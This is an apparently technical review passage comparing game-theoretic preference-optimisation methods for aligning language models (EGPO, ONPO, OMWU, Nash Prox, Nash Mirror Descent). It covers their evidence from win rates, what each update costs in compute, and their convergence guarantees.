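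Zhang and colleagues left multi-turn conversations to future work. Wu, Viano and colleagues (2026) address them in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* with Optimistic Multi-step Preference Optimization (OMPO). They treat a conversation as a game with a sequence of states, in which each player tries to win across all the steps, and apply optimistic mirror descent to it. They prove that OMPO comes within ε of equilibrium after on the order of 1/ε policy updates, and test it on multi-turn conversations and mathematical reasoning. These tests extend the method to new tasks but do not replicate the ONPO experiment.

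### A slow anchor instead of a look-ahead

The language-model experiments with Nash Prox provide only indirect evidence about the look-ahead, because the algorithm has no trial step. Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B for one epoch on about 80,200 prompts, using preferences from a two-billion-parameter model, and had Gemma-3-27B judge the results. Nash Prox won 53.4% of comparisons with online DPO and 56.3% with online IPO, each with a 99.9% confidence interval of ±1.7 points. The researchers left EGPO out of the comparison because its existing implementation was too slow.

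The judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, and Tiapkin and colleagues discarded the comparison if the verdict changed, which happened about 40% of the time. Counting those comparisons as ties lowers the two win rates to roughly 52% and 54%. Nash Prox also had the advantage of a wider search, with 27 combinations of settings compared with 9 for each of the other methods. The same judge selected the winning settings and produced the final results.

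Online IPO did best with β = 0.01. Nash Prox did best with β = 0.001, plus a pull of 0.01 towards its moving anchor, a recent version of the model. The total pull is almost the same, but at least nine-tenths of Nash Prox's pull is towards the anchor, which leaves it much freer to move away from the reference policy. That freedom may explain part of its lead. However, the search also included β = 0.001 for online IPO, which did worse with that setting, as one would expect if the moving anchor makes a weak penalty usable.

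In an earlier experiment, from the version of the work that introduced Nash Mirror Prox, Tiapkin and colleagues tested the anchor by fine-tuning a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with and without the slowly updated target network. The full method beat the version without the target network 53.8% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.2 points. Without it, the method performed about as well as online IPO, as expected, since the two are nearly identical. Despite its name, this practical version of Nash Mirror Prox had no extrapolation step, so the ablation shows the value of the slow anchor but does not test extrapolation.

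### Win rates in place of a duality gap

None of the EGPO, ONPO or Nash Prox experiments measured a duality gap for a language model. Estimating the gap would require freezing a checkpoint and training an opponent to beat it, and the result would only be a lower bound because a better opponent might exist.

Head-to-head win rates already give a lower bound on a policy's duality gap, because if any rival beats the policy with probability w, the gap is at least 2w − 1. EGPO beat one of the plain mirror descent checkpoints 57.9% of the time, so that checkpoint has a gap of at least 0.16 on the test prompts, apart from sampling error. No rival in the table beat EGPO, though an MPO checkpoint came closest with a win rate of 49.4%. This favours EGPO, but the test is weak because it includes only six other policies, none trained specifically to beat EGPO. An exact solution at β = 0.1 would probably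 have a positive gap too, because it would be the equilibrium of the regularized game rather than the unregularized one.

The win rates also show no sign of the problem that the look-ahead is meant to solve. The seven policies that Zhou and colleagues compared fall into a single order in which each beats all those below it: EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, plain mirror descent, online IPO, Nash-MD with policy gradients, and the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues call these preferences non-transitive because MPO beats Nash-MD directly but does worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy. This is not a cycle, since both beat the reference policy. The policies that Tiapkin and colleagues compared can also be put in order. Cycles might still exist among the responses to individual prompts, because averaging over many prompts would hide them.

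All these policies have between two and eight billion parameters, and each comparison was run by the group whose method won. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to run OMWU on a language model. The look-ahead methods did worse when other groups tested them on small games. ONPO failed in Chen and colleagues' games, and EGPO was unstable in Tiapkin and colleagues' contextual game.

Comparing checkpoints from the same run would test for circling more directly and would need no new training. If a plain run circles, some of its earlier checkpoints should beat later ones, whereas a run that is closing in on an equilibrium should produce checkpoints that are increasingly hard to beat. Zhou and colleagues saved ten checkpoints for each method, but their table of pairwise win rates leaves blank the cells that would compare two checkpoints of the same method.

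## What the extra step costs

A method that gets closer to equilibrium with each update can still be slower overall if its updates take longer. Counting gradient evaluations was enough to compare methods on the xy game, but updating a language model requires generating responses, querying the preference model, computing gradients, and storing weights and optimizer state in memory. Each look-ahead method increases a different combination of these requirements.

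### One update, item by item

Online IPO, the least demanding form of plain self-play, draws two responses from the current model, collects one vote and computes one gradient. Plain mirror descent in EGPO's formulation draws a third response as the opponent and compares each of the first two with it, so it needs three responses and two votes. EGPO does all of this twice, which takes six responses and four votes. Zhou and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for designs that need fewer samples.

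The table lists the resources needed for one update per pair of responses, assuming the optimizer is Adam, which keeps two running averages for every trained weight.

| Method | Responses | Votes | Gradients | Weights to keep | Optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play (online IPO) | 2 | 1 | 1 | model, reference | one set |
| Plain self-play (mirror descent) | 3 | 2 | 1 | model, reference | one set |
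| EGPO | 6 | 4 | 2 | model, reference, saved copy | one set, plus a saved copy |
| ONPO | 2 | 1 | one per fit, two fits | base policy, look-ahead policy | one set at a time |
| OMWU | 3 | 2 | 2 | model, forecast copy | one set, plus a saved copy |
| Nash Prox | 2 | 1 | 1 | model, reference, target | one set |

EGPO needs a saved copy of its starting weights because it returns to them after the trial step. With Adam, the trial step also changes the optimizer's running averages. The theory doesn't include these averages, so it doesn't specify whether to restore them. For a model with four billion parameters, a second copy of the weights takes about 8 GB at 16-bit precision, while a second copy of Adam's averages takes 32 GB at the usual 32-bit precision.

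An implementation of EGPO could cut the responses from six to four by using the same pairs in both half-steps, since only the opponent has to come from the trial policy. But the sampling errors of the two half-steps would then no longer be independent, and the theorem on noisy payoffs assumes that the second error averages zero whatever the trial policy turns out to be.

OMWU needs only one new payoff measurement per step, but training a neural network with it still uses a second gradient. In the version that Chen and colleagues use, each iteration computes two gradients at the current weights, one against the previous opponents and one against new ones. The table assumes that training keeps the previous batch with its votes, so only the gradient against new opponents needs new data. Training could also store the old gradient and compute just one per update, but the stored gradient would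 come from slightly outdated weights. OMWU needs no reference model, because its loss measures log-ratios relative to the current policy, and these are all zero at the current weights.

ONPO uses the same batch of responses and votes for both of its fits. Nash Prox takes a single step but has to keep the target model in memory. Training runs the target only forwards, to get log-probabilities, and never computes gradients through it. Tiapkin and colleagues call the extra memory marginal, or negligible with low-rank adapters (LoRA), a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

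### Breaking even

Suppose that generation takes 60% of the time of a plain mirror-descent update, votes 10% and gradients 30%, and that each of these times grows in proportion to the counts above. An EGPO update then takes twice as long, as it would under any other split, because it doubles all three items. The split changes the relative time only for methods that repeat part of the work, so the next table also shows a case with 80% for generation, 5% for votes and 15% for gradients.

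| Method | Time per update, generation 60% | Time per update, generation 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Nash Prox | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Plain mirror descent | 1 | 1 |
| ONPO, one pass per fit | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| OMWU | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| EGPO with reused pairs | 1.6 | 1.47 |
| EGPO | 2 | 2 |

(The Nash Prox entries assume that running the target forwards adds a quarter to the gradient cost.)

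To be as efficient as plain mirror descent, an EGPO update has to reduce the logarithm of the error twice as much as a mirror descent update does. To be as efficient as online IPO, it has to reduce it about 2.7 times as much. Whether it does depends heavily on β, the weight of the KL penalty. The next table compares the progress made by extragradient and plain updates. The middle column uses the proven rates of Nash Mirror Prox and magnetic mirror descent. The last column uses the actual behaviour near the equilibrium of the three-response example, with the best step size for the plain method and the largest step size that the Nash Mirror Prox theorem allows for extragradient.

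| β | Ratio of proven rates | Ratio on the three-response example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.03 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 430 |

On the example, extragradient converges fast enough to make up for its extra computation once β falls to just below 0.03. This column favors the plain method, because its step size is unrestricted while extragradient's must stay within the range the theorem covers. If extragradient could also use its best step size, which is well beyond that range, the ratio at β = 0.1 would be 4.3. The extra half-step is therefore worth computing when the penalty is weak, but may or may not be at β = 0.1, the value in EGPO's language-model run.

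In that run, EGPO stayed ahead of plain mirror descent from the second epoch on, even when the plain run got twice as many epochs. Zhou and colleagues compare the methods at equal epochs but don't say whether the trial step uses its own batch of prompts. If it does, an EGPO epoch contains half as many updates and takes about as long as a plain one, so the comparison at equal epochs was already fair and doubling the plain run's epochs gave it an unfair advantage.

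The optimistic forecast is much cheaper in the ONPO runs that Zhang and colleagues published. At the unit costs of the 60% case, generating eight responses per prompt and making the ten comparisons of a knockout tournament costs 2.1 before any training. The three training passes over the data add 0.9. Fitting the look-ahead policy takes one of those passes with Llama-3 and two with Mistral, so leaving it out would save only 10% of the total with Llama-3 and 20% with Mistral. Most of the cost comes from choosing good pairs, which a method without a forecast could do just as well.

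### A thousand GPU-hours

Tiapkin and colleagues left the extragradient method EGPO out of their language-model tests because they estimated that it would need on the order of 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration. They attribute the high estimate to the reference implementation, which repeatedly moves the optimizer state out of GPU memory and back.

Their own runs show how much of this the algorithm could explain. Each took about 11 hours on two A100 GPUs, with a third GPU for the preference model, or 33 GPU-hours. Compared with online IPO, EGPO needs three times the responses, four times the votes and twice the gradients. Whatever the split between these, the algorithm by itself should need between 66 and 132 GPU-hours. That leaves a factor of roughly 8 to 15 for the code, if the estimate is right. (It is only an estimate, from a group with a competing method.)

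Moving the optimizer state shouldn't take long in their setting either. They trained rank-16 adapters on a four-billion-parameter model, so they trained at most about 30 million weights. With Adam's averages, these take up about 360 MB, which a typical connection between GPU and main memory moves in about 15 milliseconds. Four transfers per update would add two or three minutes over the 2,505 updates of a run. Even if they had trained all four billion weights, the transfers would take about five hours. A program could also avoid the transfers by keeping the trial weights in a second adapter.

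Results from small games support the same reading. When Tiapkin and colleagues implemented all the methods themselves for their contextual game, every method, including EGPO, finished 25 random seeds in under five minutes. They also left out Nash-MD as too slow, but its slowness comes from the method itself, which samples from a geometric mixture of two models and so has to run both for every token.

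The estimate affected the evidence. Tiapkin and colleagues tried 27 settings for Nash Prox at 33 GPU-hours each, or about 890 in total. By their figures, a single EGPO run would have used more compute than that entire search.

Chen and colleagues report that on small matrix games, nested methods such as ONPO took 3 to 10 times as long as EGPO, OMWU and plain mirror descent, with up to ten inner gradient steps per fit. These games require no response generation, and computing a payoff takes a single matrix product, so gradient steps account for nearly all the time. A language model can be trained for several gradient steps on the same generated responses. Ten gradient steps per batch would make a plain update take 3.7 times as long in the 60% case and 2.4 times as long in the 80% case.

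Nobody has measured how much compute OMWU needs on a language model. By the counts above, it should take less time than EGPO, so Chen and colleagues probably lacked the resources for any experiment on a language model.

### Runs of three iterations

All these break-even figures assume a run long enough for a convergence rate to matter. For the three to five iterations of ONPO's runs, one can simply write out what the forecast does. Let r_t be the payoffs measured in round t. If every fit reaches its target, the policy after K rounds has the logits

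θ_1 + η(r_1 + … + r_K) + ηr_K.

Plain self-play has the same formula without the final term, though the two methods' payoffs differ after the first round. After one round, the optimistic update is exactly a plain step of twice the length. After three rounds, it matches the plain formula with the last payoff counted twice. Plain self-play with a larger η would therefore be a sensible control for a short run, and it would require no extra computation.

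A short run also weakens the main argument against deploying the average policy, which is that storing thousands of models is impractical. Three copies of an eight-billion-parameter model take about 48 GB at 16-bit precision, and three sets of adapters take far less. A server could pick one of the three at random for each prompt.

The three-response game is a case where this would help. With exact fits at η = 100, ONPO's policy jumps from a to c, then splits its answers between b and c in the third round. The last policy has a duality gap of 0.2, worse than the 0.13 of the uniform policy it started from. The average of the three policies is (1/3, 1/6, 1/2), which is the Nash policy. That is partly luck, since the game's round numbers produce an exact tie between b and c in the final round. But plain self-play with the same η shows a similar pattern, with a gap of 0.4 for the last policy and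 0.1 for the average.

With short steps, averaging doesn't help. After three rounds of plain self-play at η = 4, the last policy has a gap of 0.065 and the average has a gap of 0.072, because the policy hasn't yet moved far enough around the circle for its errors to cancel. ONPO's fits probably stopped well short of their targets, so its real runs may have been closer to the short-step case.

### Look-ahead updates without training

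The optimistic update is at its cheapest when no network has to learn anything. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged and solve a small game for each prompt. Their *Nash Mirror Descent* works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the model.
2. Ask a preference model to compare every pair, which takes N(N − 1)/2 queries.
3. Run optimistic mirror descent on the resulting N × N matrix, starting from the uniform policy.
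4. Average the policies from all the steps and draw the answer from that average.

The third step applies ONPO's two updates, with 1/β in place of η. The theory applies as written because the policy is tabular, the payoffs are exact for the given preference model, and averaging policies involves only N numbers. With β = 2, Hosseini and colleagues prove that the duality gap within the sampled game is at most (4 log N + 1)/T after T updates. This is the corrected form of ONPO's bound on the average policy.

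For the 64 responses in Hosseini and colleagues' main tests, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes at most about 1,770 updates, or some seven million multiplications. An eight-billion-parameter model does about a thousand times as much arithmetic to produce one token. The look-ahead therefore takes very little compute, but so do its alternatives. Hosseini and colleagues also propose *Best-of-Nash*, which finds the equilibrium exactly by linear programming, and at this size it also takes little compute compared with the queries.

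Most of the extra work is in the queries, because comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 of them for each prompt. Tiapkin and colleagues trained on about 80,200 prompts with one comparison each, so the inference-time method would use as many queries after answering about 40 prompts. Hosseini and colleagues list the number of queries as a limitation and suggest choosing pairs selectively. The method makes most sense for people who can't change the model's weights or have few prompts to answer.

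Nash Mirror Descent raised the win rate of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model against reference answers by 10 to 24 percentage points on three public datasets, with 100 prompts from each. On one dataset, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuning with Nash-MD for one epoch raised the win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%, while Nash Mirror Descent reached 52.0%. But the fine-tuned model needed only one response per prompt, while Nash Mirror Descent needed 64 responses and 2,016 comparisons.

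A much simpler rule does almost as well as Best-of-Nash. It picks the Borda winner, the response with the highest average win rate against the other 63, and it came within about three points on every dataset, a gap too small to distinguish with 100 prompts. Hosseini and colleagues looked into why and found that the Borda winner beat every other response head to head in 73.8% of the sampled games, so the Nash policy was to always give that response. They note that the simpler rule has no guarantee in the remaining games. Still, the preference model's choices formed a cycle among the top responses in at most about a quarter of cases, and without such a cycle plain self-play doesn't circle either.

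Their guarantee for the full game, which includes responses outside the sample, is much weaker. It bounds the duality gap by 5εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C is one over the probability of the language model's rarest response. C is at least the number of possible responses, so with two responses and an error of 0.1, the bound is at least 1, the largest possible gap. The theorem also requires N to exceed C. In practice, the method finds a policy that is hard to beat with the other answers the language model produced, but it can't supply a good answer that the model almost never gives.
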